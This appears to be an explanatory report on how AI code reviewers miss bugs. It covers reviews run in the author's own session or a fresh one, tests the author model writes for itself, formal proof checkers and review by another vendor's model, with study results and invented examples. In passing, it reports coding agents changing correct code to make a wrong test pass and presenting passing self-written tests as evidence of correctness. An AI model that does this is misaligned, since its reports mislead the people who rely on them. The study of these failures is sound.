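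In a pull request for Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, all the models approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code didn't implement it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. The researchers found these cases by reading a small sample, so they can't say how common the problem is. But the reviewers ran code in only about 8% of their steps, so they would often have had to accept claims about the code's behaviour without testing them.

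A team can give the reviewer the user's original request instead of the agent's description, or have the reviewer list its findings before reading the description. Removing every code comment would go too far, since some explain why an odd-looking line is necessary. The original request can also bias the reviewer, because if the user told the agent to fix the key, both will start from the theory that the key is the problem.

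### Mistakes that survive a fresh session

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on how much the conversation matters. GPT-5 ranked its own patches almost perfectly in a new conversation and clearly worse in the original one, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well in both. The difference may depend on how many errors each model could recognise. GPT-5 could identify nearly all of its failing patches, so leniency towards its own work could make its reviews much worse. Claude missed more than 70% of the planted errors in either kind of session, and starting a new session doesn't help a model find errors it can't recognise.

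Reviewers can miss many bugs even in a fresh session. Yang, He and colleagues tested reviewers that had not seen the conversation or the thinking behind the change. The best one, Claude Opus 5, still left 28% of the known bugs out of its five most important comments. Across six leading models, the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

A fresh session is still the better default, because it removes a bias that better instructions or longer reasoning may not. Khullar and colleagues note that developers may be tempted to continue the original conversation because the provider can reuse stored computation, but Song points out that a fresh review can still be cheaper because it processes much less text. The mistakes that remain in a fresh session come from the model's weights, a misread specification or claims in the code itself.

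## Experiments on tests written by the author model

A reviewer can check a claim about code by running the code. A test calls a function with some input and compares the result with an expected answer. Although the computer makes the comparison, a coding agent that writes a test takes the expected answer from its own reading of the task, so a passing test may not be independent evidence that the code is correct. Software engineers use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing the right answer for a given input.

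Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders of €50 or more and charges €5 otherwise. The author model misreads this as "more than €50", so its function charges €5 for an order of exactly €50. Here are four tests it could write:

| Order | Expected charge | Result on the faulty function | Result on a correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | €0 | pass | pass |
| €50 | €0 | fail | pass |
| €50 | €5 | pass | fail |
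| €40 | €0 | fail | fail |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs give different results on its input. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. Both €50 tests trigger the fault, but only the one that expects €0 detects it. A model that misread the rule will write the test that expects €5, which will pass on the faulty program.

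The usual measures of test quality don't reveal the problem. The €60 test and the wrong €50 test together run every line of the function, so coverage is 100%. Mutation testing is a stricter measure, in which a tool makes small changes to the program and counts how many cause a test to fail. If the tool changes "more than 50" to "50 or more", the wrong test fails and the suite's score rises, even though that change is the correct fix.

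### Tests written before and after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much having already seen faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each attempted Python tasks from three benchmarks, ten times per task. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The model that wrote the solution then wrote new tests.

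Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. The description-only tests had a higher detection rate for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

For writing tests, access to the code seems to matter more than the conversation, although the conversation did affect how models rated finished patches. When models received the description and the faulty code in a new conversation, their tests' fault detection rate was about 13 points lower than with the description alone, about the same loss as in the original conversation. Once a model had the code, adding the description improved detection by less than 2 points. A reviewer that starts a new session but reads the diff before writing its tests could therefore lose most of the benefit of the new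 session.

Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the gap. Both kinds of suite ran more than 95% of the lines. When Claude Haiku saw the code and had to question its own tests, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Even when the models were asked to reason step by step, detection stayed about 13 points below the description-only result. Tests from the description often triggered fewer faults but detected more, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests' expected answers made the difference, though they did not check those answers directly.

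Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. A model that misreads a description once can misread it again in a new conversation, and many tests never include the input that would expose the fault.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found an even larger gap between triggering faults and detecting them. They collected 6,066 hard-to-trigger faults in code written by the same five models. Test suites chosen for high coverage or mutation scores triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. When a model rewrote the expected answers from the task description without seeing the code, detection rose by about 7 percentage points on average. Half of the initial programs were written from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions, so the right answer may have been unclear for some of these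 faults.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) separates the choice of test inputs from the expected answers. When a model wrote both, its programs scored up to 40% higher on its own tests than on the official ones. When the model chose the inputs but correct solutions supplied the answers, the scores were at most 5% higher. The models' own tests still caught some of their errors.

### Tests that confirm a bug

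Faulty code misleads a model even when a person wrote the code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 318 Java methods from open-source projects, each with a buggy version and the developers' fix. One method should return true if two pieces of text contain the same characters, but the buggy version returned false when Java stored them as different types. A model shown this version wrote a test that expected false.

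The researchers call such a test misguided, because it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one. An effective test does the opposite. These are the average shares of all generated tests across eleven models, two of which they ran both with and without extended reasoning:

| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
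| Buggy code and a model-written description of its purpose | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the model-written description | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Only a description written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The percentages are small because most tests use inputs on which both versions behave the same. Of the tests that passed on the buggy code, about 94% also passed on the fixed code, so they provided no evidence about the bug.

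Neither the warning nor the description helped much while the code remained visible. Removing the code helped more, even though a model had written the description from that same buggy code. With the better description, the tests found bugs in 87 methods on average, up from 45 with the buggy code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions stated the correct behaviour for 62% of the methods and repeated the bug for 15%.

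Better models may not solve this problem. Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code (correlation 0.72). Zhao and colleagues suggest that models which understand code well are also more easily misled by buggy code.

### When another agent writes the tests

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared an author model's tests with those of a separate agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, including a room-booking system, five times each. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so the researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults the test suites detected. The author model's own tests detected 85.1% of them. Tests written by a second copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session detected 95.4%, and tests written by GPT-5.5 in the same role detected 85.1%.

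In this experiment, the author model's code followed the rules, but its tests didn't check all of them. For example, one service used a key to stop a retried payment from going through twice. The model correctly tied the key to the user but didn't test this, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the key to the login session instead.

The second agent's advantage may partly reflect extra work. It used about 126,000 tokens per program, compared with about 70,000 for GPT-5.5, and could add tests after seeing which small changes to the code its first tests had missed. Sion and April warn that the result for this one pair of models can't separate the effect of the vendor from that of the model's ability.

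Agents that saw the code from the start detected 93.7% of the faults, and agents that never saw it detected 90.6%. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments because the code here was correct, so reading it revealed the right answers. A reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the code is correct. Reading the code first also seemed to make agents miss gaps in the specification. The Claude agents that began with the specification asked in eight of ten runs whether an empty payment key was valid, while the agent that began with the code never asked.

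Other systems hide the author's code from the tester. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the test agent sees only the reported problem and the original project. The system confirms that the agent's test fails on the original project before a second agent uses the test to guide a repair. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the tester can run the program but not read its source. However, the author and tester still work from the same description, and Ron and colleagues traced failures shared by models from different vendors to a few weak points in the specification.

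### Reviewers that run code and other tools

Running the code helps a reviewer most when the reviewer also has reliable expected answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave six reviewer models the results of official tests for patches by coding agents. On 122 new cases, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer sound ones, and two made no mistakes. Ordinary review has no official tests for the new behaviour. When Guo and colleagues supplied structured but unchecked evidence instead, reviewers caught more faulty patches but also rejected more sound ones.

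*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that Claude Code fixed 64% of reported problems when it could run code and 63% when it couldn't. Running code may help more with review than with repair, but the result suggests that letting an agent run code helps little if it doesn't know which outcome to check.

Some tools need no expected answer for each input, but they still leave part of the judgement to a reader:

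| Check | What the computer settles | What still depends on a reading of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Whether the output matches the expected answer | The expected answer and the choice of input |
| Property-based test | Whether a general rule holds for many generated inputs | The rule |
| Fuzzer | Whether unusual or random inputs crash the program | Whether results are right when nothing crashes |
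| Static analyser | Whether the code contains a known dangerous pattern | Whether harmless-looking code does what the user wanted |
| Proof checker | Whether the program meets a formal specification on all allowed inputs | The specification |

A fuzzer could try a million orders on the faulty delivery function without causing a crash. A property-based test might check that a larger order never costs more to deliver, but that is true of both the faulty and the correct function. These tools are better suited to finding crashes and familiar security holes, which almost any reader would agree are wrong.

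### What a proof checker proves

A proof checker can cover every input, which no test suite can do for most programs. But it proves only what the specification states, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that the checker will accept a specification that requires nothing.

In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but about 95% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. The prompt, copied from an earlier study, included an example that also lacked such a statement. The checker still proved other properties, such as that the programs terminate.

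Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which every proof had to refer to a separate specification. Of the Rust programs it fully verified, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes the check.

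Faulty code can mislead models when they write specifications, just as it does when they write tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs with their requirements and asked for formal specifications, without saying that the programs were wrong. For only about a quarter of the programs did the models produce a valid specification that the researchers could classify as matching the requirement. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 incorrect programs passed the proof checker. In 27 cases the specification had followed the faulty code, and in the other six it was too weak.

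A successful proof was still useful evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the checker accepted 25% of correct programs and 3.7% of incorrect ones, so a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass. A failed proof was much weaker evidence of an error, because three quarters of the correct programs also failed.

Models can do much better on other tasks, such as writing specifications. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 97.4% of the specifications that a system generated for plain-language problems matched the intended meaning. Property-based testing had caught two of the seven wrong specifications that a model judge had accepted. Writing specifications in two formal languages makes identical errors rarer. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that two wrong specifications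 had the same meaning in 25.2% of pairs written in one language and 21.9% of pairs written in two. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

### Approving because the tests pass

Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes contain a subtle fault, all sound changes pass their tests, and the author model's tests detect 14% of the faults, the rate in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. The tests stop 28 faulty changes, and 172 of the 972 that pass are still faulty. A passing suite therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 17.7%. If the tests detected 25% of faults, the chance would fall to 15.8%. The researchers chose hard faults, and the result would be better with easier ones.

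In practice, a reviewer learns even less from passing tests, because a coding agent usually keeps editing until its tests pass. Sound and faulty changes therefore both tend to arrive with a passing suite. The tests may have improved the code, but they can also make it worse. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that a wrong expectation in a test can redirect a repair, for example when an agent changes correct code to make the test pass.

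Tests written by the author model may not run more of the change than the project's existing tests do. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents had added both code and tests. The agents' tests increased coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

A reviewer that approves because the author's tests pass is mostly relying on the author's reading of the task. It can check more independently by working out a few expected answers from the original request before it opens the diff or the tests. For the delivery rule, it would work out what delivery should cost on an order of exactly €50. If it answers €0, the mismatch with the author's passing test, which expects €5, exposes the fault. If it misreads "€50 or more" as the author did, it will approve both the function and the test.

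## Trials of review by another vendor's model

A model that misread "€50 or more" when writing code may misread it again when reviewing that code. A model from another developer might read it correctly, which is the main argument for cross-vendor review. In April 2026, GitHub added a feature called Rubber Duck to its command-line coding agent. When a Claude model does the coding, GPT-5.4 criticises its plans, code and tests. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work still has the blind spots that came from its training data. A month later, GitHub (2026) extended the feature so that a Claude model also reviews the work of GPT models.

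GitHub tested the first pairing on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the reviewer caught a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which dropped three of the four categories from every search. GitHub's announcement doesn't report a result with a second Claude model as the reviewer, so the gain might have come from using another vendor's model or from having any capable model review the work.

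### Every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

Xiang and colleagues ran the missing comparison between self-review and review by another vendor's model, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They chose 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The problems came out after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the solutions. Each model wrote a Python program for every problem, then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a complete program.

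| Author | Reviewer | Working drafts | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Working programs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 (84.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 (89.7%) |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 (82.8%) |

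Self-review of GPT-5.5's drafts added 15 working programs and review by Claude added 21, so most of the benefit did not depend on changing vendor. Both gains were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even without a correction, the six-program difference between the reviewers would be significant only if there were no problem where the self-reviewed program worked and the Claude-reviewed one failed. If there were one such problem and seven where only the Claude-reviewed program worked, the p-value would be 0.07.

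GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own failing drafts, so sharing the writer's weights can't have stopped it from catching most of the mistakes. Many were probably slips that a second attempt could avoid. Some of the failures may not have been programming mistakes. In one of Claude's 26 fixes, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

Each reviewer fixed three of Claude's drafts. The loss under GPT-5.5 came entirely from regressions. In one problem, Claude had correctly used a sorted list to compute the median of a moving window of numbers, and GPT-5.5 replaced this with a method that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues read a selection of cases and noticed that helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones tended to discard a sound design. They didn't count how often each reviewer rewrote a program.

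The set-up encouraged rewriting, because the prompt asked the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, and the reviewer had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changes. When a pull request reviewer wrongly objects to working code, the result is a regression only if someone acts on the objection and the project's tests don't catch the damage. GPT-5.5 would therefore probably do less harm as a reviewer that only writes comments than the 13 broken programs suggest.

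### A stronger reviewer or a different vendor

Claude solved many more of these problems alone than GPT-5.5 did. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude as the reviewer therefore changes the reviewer's skill as well as its vendor, and the reverse swap brings in a weaker reviewer. Neither comparison alone can separate the effect of skill from the effect of vendor.

The GPT-5.5 drafts may have been unnecessary. If Claude had ignored them and solved every problem itself, we would expect about 106 working programs, its total as an author, compared with the 104 it reached as a reviewer. Having Claude write the program alone cost $0.23 and took 86 seconds per problem, versus $0.44 and 112 seconds for a GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review.

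Earlier work on weaker models also suggests that the reviewer's skill matters. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson and colleagues, 2024), with which Xiang and colleagues compare their result, tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models gained only modestly from repairing their own programs, limited by the quality of their feedback on their own code. Gains were larger when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's drafts, and feedback from people worked better still.

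Xiang and colleagues tested every pairing, so we can partly cancel out the difference in skill between the models by combining the two cross-vendor pairs and comparing them with the two self-reviews combined. Each model then appears once as author and once as reviewer in each group. The cross-vendor pairs produced 200 working programs out of 232 and the self-reviews produced 204, so changing vendor brought no overall gain.

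Averaged over the two models that wrote the drafts, cross-vendor reviewers fixed 54% of failing drafts, compared with 47% for self-review, but they also broke 9% of working drafts, compared with 5%. The total combines these opposite effects. Both models broke a larger share of the other's working programs than of their own. This pattern would result if models were more likely to find fault with unfamiliar code. But only ten of Claude's drafts failed, so a single extra fix would move one of the repair averages by five points.

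A much larger crossed experiment favours changing families more clearly, although it includes no programming tasks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, models judged solutions to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions from themselves, from their own family and from other families. The study defines the gain from a checker as

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

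If 60% of an author model's solutions are right, and 75% of those a checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker and author came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Among pairs from different families, checkers also accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar, which suggests that the difference between the models mattered and not only the checker's skill.

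The contrast was largest for the strongest models, but the measure is less fair for them. Review can add at most 10 points when the author model is right 90% of the time, but up to 50 when it is right half the time. A strong model that reviews other families mostly checks the work of weaker models, so its gains can be larger there even if it is no better at judging their work than its own family's.

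The strongest model families may also gain little from self-checking because they already check while they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Xiang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Claude, which took 86 seconds on a draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5.

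### Planted defects and three outside reviewers

The experiment that compared fresh and same-session reviews also had reviewers from other vendors. Song gave the 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with their 150 planted errors, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each outside model reviewed every item with and without the original request:

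| Reviewer in a fresh session | Original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | withheld | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | given | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | withheld | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | given | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | withheld | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | given | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
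| Gemini 2.5 Flash | withheld | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

No outside reviewer's F1 score differed significantly from Claude's. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed more from each other than either did from Claude's, so the choice of outside model mattered at least as much as the decision to use one.

The planted errors fell into five types, including wrong facts, internal contradictions and missing functions. With the request, GPT-5.4 found a larger share of every type than Claude did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found a smaller share of every type. This looks more like a difference in general skill than in blind spots, since if vendors had distinct blind spots, we might expect GPT-5.4 to do better than Claude on some types and worse on others.

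Song's strongest result for mixing vendors comes from comparing pairs of reviews. Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85, a significant difference (p = 0.006). This is partly because GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude on its own. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64, as many as the two Claude reviews together.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews are therefore the better comparison for the mixed pair. They found 76 of 145 errors (52%), after Song left out an item with a failed session, and the mixed pair found 82 (57%). That difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Two Claude reviews found 43%, so using GPT-5.4 twice could account for about 10 of the 14 points that the mixed pair gained over them. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 errors to 87.

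The second vendor's model found errors that the first had missed, but the mixed pair found only 85 errors in total, compared with about 96 expected if the two models missed errors independently.

Only a third of the items were code, and on those Claude's own review scored highest, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors, with a recall of 40.0% against 36.7%, but more of its comments matched no planted error. Some of those comments may have been right, because the scoring counted any real defect that nobody had planted as a false alarm. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored far higher than Claude, at 42.1% against 24.5%. The mixed pair's advantage may therefore come more from reviewing prose than from reviewing code.

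Withholding the request had no consistent effect. It raised the average F1 of both Gemini models by 2 to 3 points, but most of Flash's increase disappears if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. GPT-5.4's average barely changed, although its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. Song didn't test these differences for significance. The fall on code is plausible, since a reviewer that doesn't know what a function should do can miss that it does something else.

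### What the planted errors can't test

The errors Claude planted may not resemble the ones it makes by accident, and it may be able to recognise the planted ones. Song's trial can therefore show whether two reviewers find different things, but not whether a reviewer misses the typical mistakes of its own model family.

In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh reviews in English, while the error descriptions were in Korean, and this mismatch may also have favoured GPT-5.4. The automatic scoring could also credit a reviewer that named the right line but described the wrong fault, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

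Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in separate runs, and the published pairs use the run with 56. Whichever runs were combined, mixed pairs found more of the errors (45% to 57%) than pairs of Claude reviews did (30% to 43%). But all of these combinations reuse the same few reviews of the same items.

Song also looked for the effect in ReaLMistake, an older collection of model responses that people had checked for errors. Pairing a model's review of its own response with a review by Claude 3 Opus gave recall 0.5 percentage points higher than two self-reviews did, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The models were from early 2024, and the two self-reviews differed only in the wording of the prompt, so this test neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

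### False alarms about unfamiliar tools

A reviewer model from another vendor can also have less training data about the tools in the code than the author model has. Suppose a library added a function in March, and the author model's training data ends in June but the reviewer model's ends the previous December. The author model uses the function correctly, and the reviewer model reports that it doesn't exist.

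Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms (9%) to this kind of gap in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. These counts are rough because they come from a keyword search that nobody checked by hand. Severity labels did little to help separate such comments from real findings, because the outside reviewers marked 55% of all their false alarms as major or critical, compared with 28% in Claude's reviews.

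The reviewer's training date probably matters more than its vendor. An older model from the author's family would raise the same false alarm, while a newer one from a competitor would not. A reviewer that shares the author's knowledge has the opposite weakness, because it may find a function the author invented just as plausible as the author did. In both cases, the reviewer can check whether the function exists by opening the installed library or trying to import the function, which Song's Gemini reviewers could not do.

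### Defects that the author model made itself

For code, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) uses errors a model made while solving problems, rather than planted ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, wrote solutions to 540 short Python problems in two rounds. Dong kept the 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Several models then read each program and marked any problem they found as serious enough to block the change or as advisory.

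The main comparison was between GPT-5.6 Terra, from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger relative of the author. Each read every program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any of the eight readings flagged it:

| Reviewer | What counts as a flag | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | blocking problems only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | blocking problems only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
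| GPT-5.6 Terra | any problem | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | any problem | 59.1% | 34.0% |

If only blocking problems count, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reviewer from the other vendor, is far ahead. If every comment counts, Sonnet, which belongs to the author's model family, finds many more faulty programs but also raises more false alarms. Terra's sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5 under either rule, while Sonnet's is almost zero for blocking problems and 0.6 for all comments. Sonnet evidently commented on many of the faulty programs but rarely called the problem serious. A team that looked only at blocked changes would conclude that Sonnet couldn't see its own family's mistakes, when much of the gap came from its high threshold for calling a problem blocking.

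The two models also ran under different settings. Dong's system set the temperature to zero for the Claude models, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, but let GPT-5.6 Terra's answers vary. At temperature zero, eight readings find little more than one does. From the first reading to the eighth, the share of faulty programs flagged as blocking rose by 19 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and by 3 for Sonnet, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 26.

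When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own programs, it flagged 12.7 percentage points fewer of the faulty ones than GPT-5.6 Terra did, with a margin of error almost as large as the difference. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra, which come from the same vendor, differed by nearly as much. After four readings each, Astra flagged 11.5 points more of the faulty programs, at about the same rate of false alarms.

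The outside reviewer had a clearer advantage in a second experiment. Haiku wrote programs for steps of scientific research problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones in eight readings. Haiku itself flagged about 26% and 18%. A lower threshold for flagging doesn't alone explain the difference, because d′, which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty programs from correct ones, was about 1.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.3 for Haiku. But Haiku is a small model, and a larger Claude model might have done as well as GPT-5.6 Terra. When the task described the whole research problem instead of the single step, the share of correct programs that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged rose from 36% to 69%.

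Many of the defects in the first experiment may be impossible for any vendor's model to catch. Three of the reviewers, GPT-5.6 Terra, Haiku and GPT-6 Astra, all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two models rated these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them the problem description did not determine the answer that the hidden test expected. One of the raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments, so the labels are not independent. If the labels are right, those 44 programs failed because the description left out a fact about what the user wanted, and a reviewer from another vendor would lack that fact too.

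### Whole projects and newer models

Yang and colleagues tested reviewers on 1,000 pull requests with known bugs. Unlike contest problems, which fit on a page, pull requests can depend on thousands of files. The researchers also tried combining reviews. In one arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each pull request three times and a coordinating agent merged the results into one list. In another, the three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

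Three reviews by different models did not catch more bugs than three reviews by the same model, except when only the first comment was counted. For bugs that people had caught before the merge, a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol identified the bug in its first five comments in 65.6% of cases, compared with 68.0% for three reviews by the same model and 66.8% for three reviews by different models. For bugs that people found only after the merge, the figures were 49.0%, 53.6% and 52.8%.

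This comparison controls for skill better than Song's does, because the three models were about equally good reviewers on their own. With no weak partner in the group, a large benefit from mixing them should have been visible. However, two of the three models came from OpenAI, and the coordinating agent may have dropped some correct findings when it merged the lists. The pull requests came from open-source history going back to 2015, so no reviewer was checking its own family's code. The result is therefore some evidence about mixing reviewers, but not about matching a reviewer to an author.

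Self-review also seems to achieve much less on whole projects than on contest problems. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote patches for 500 real problems from open-source projects, then reviewed each patch using a written guide to checking its assumptions. As in the contest experiment, the model could not run tests. The original and reviewed patches both passed the hidden tests in 405 cases and both failed in 85.

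That leaves ten patches whose result changed. Even if all ten were repairs, GPT-5.5 would have fixed only 10 of 95 failing patches (11%), compared with 64% of its failing contest programs. The gains on LiveCodeBench are therefore a poor guide to what to expect on real pull requests. The failures that remain in a large project may depend on files the model never opened or on behaviour the problem report didn't mention. The experiment had no reviewer from another vendor, so it can't show whether one would have found more.

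### Separating vendor from skill

To measure the effect of changing vendor, an experimenter needs at least two models of different strength from each of two vendors. All four would write code for the same tasks, and all four would review all of it. In this invented example, a stronger reviewer finds 20 points more of the defects, and a reviewer from another vendor finds 10 points more than an equally strong one from the author's vendor:

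| Reviewer | Recall on vendor P's code | Recall on vendor Q's code |
|---|---|---|
| P, weaker model | 35% | 45% |
| P, stronger model | 55% | 65% |
| Q, weaker model | 45% | 35% |
| Q, stronger model | 65% | 55% |

A trial that compared only P's weaker model with Q's stronger one on P's code would show a gain of 30 points from changing vendor. A trial that compared only P's stronger model with Q's weaker one would show a loss of 10. Both results are misleading, since the true effect of changing vendor is a gain of 10 points. The full table shows this effect because each reviewer and each vendor's code appears equally often in the four cross-vendor cells, which average 55%, and the four same-vendor cells, which average 45%.

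The experimenter should also record which cells use the same model as author and reviewer. If a model misses more defects in its own code than in a related model's code, a team could get part of the benefit of review by another vendor's model by having a different model from the same vendor review the code.

A trial should measure each reviewer's skill rather than assume it, because Guo and colleagues found that a reviewer's size did not consistently predict how well it judged coding agents' patches. The trial should also measure how often each reviewer raises false alarms, as the reversal in Dong's results shows. Dong proposes asking each model to report problems at several levels of severity, so that the experimenter can compare the models at cutoffs where they flag the same share of correct programs. The models should also run with the same sampling settings.

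Each model would also have to repeat its reviews, because results from the same setup can vary by more than the effect under study. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested several versions of a review system on eight programs with planted defects, three times each. Two versions had the same instructions in their first round, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20. A trial comparing models from two vendors might mistake a difference like this for an effect of the vendor.

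Repeated attempts on the same programs can't replace a large number of different defects, however. In about two thirds of Kwon's combinations of program and version, all three attempts had the same result, so the second and third added little information. One difference between two versions looked significant when Kwon treated the 24 attempts as independent (p = 0.017), but not when the eight programs were the units of analysis (p = 0.06). An experimenter would need about 390 independent reviews of faulty programs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55%, as in the invented example. Dong had 110 faulty programs from 56 problems, and Xiang and colleagues had 43 failing drafts.

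## Experiments on telling the reviewer to be adversarial

A team can also keep its reviewer model and change the instructions, which is cheaper than adding another vendor. The simplest adversarial instruction is to tell the reviewer that the code contains a bug. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) gave the model a function with the prompt "It contains a bug. Find the bug and explain how to fix it." Every function in that study did contain a bug, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. In ordinary review, many changes have no bugs, so the instruction would often be false.

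Other prompts assign the reviewer a role. For a change to a login page, the prompt might read: "You are an attacker who can send any request to this page. Find a way to log in as another user." A team can also split the review into separate passes, such as one for security holes and one for logic errors. In a debate, several copies of a model read the same change, criticise each other's findings and settle on a verdict.

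### Threshold, attention and knowledge

An instruction can lower the reviewer's threshold for reporting or direct its attention to a case it would have skipped, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A model that mistakes local time for UTC will still treat the faulty line as correct, even when it is instructed to assume there is a bug. It will then look for the bug elsewhere and may report a harmless line.

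In this invented example, one reviewer reads the same 100 faulty and 100 sound changes with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Review this change." | 50 | 16 | 1.0 |
| "This change contains a bug. Find it." | 84 | 50 | 1.0 |
| "Test every comparison at its exact limit." | 69 | 16 | 1.5 |

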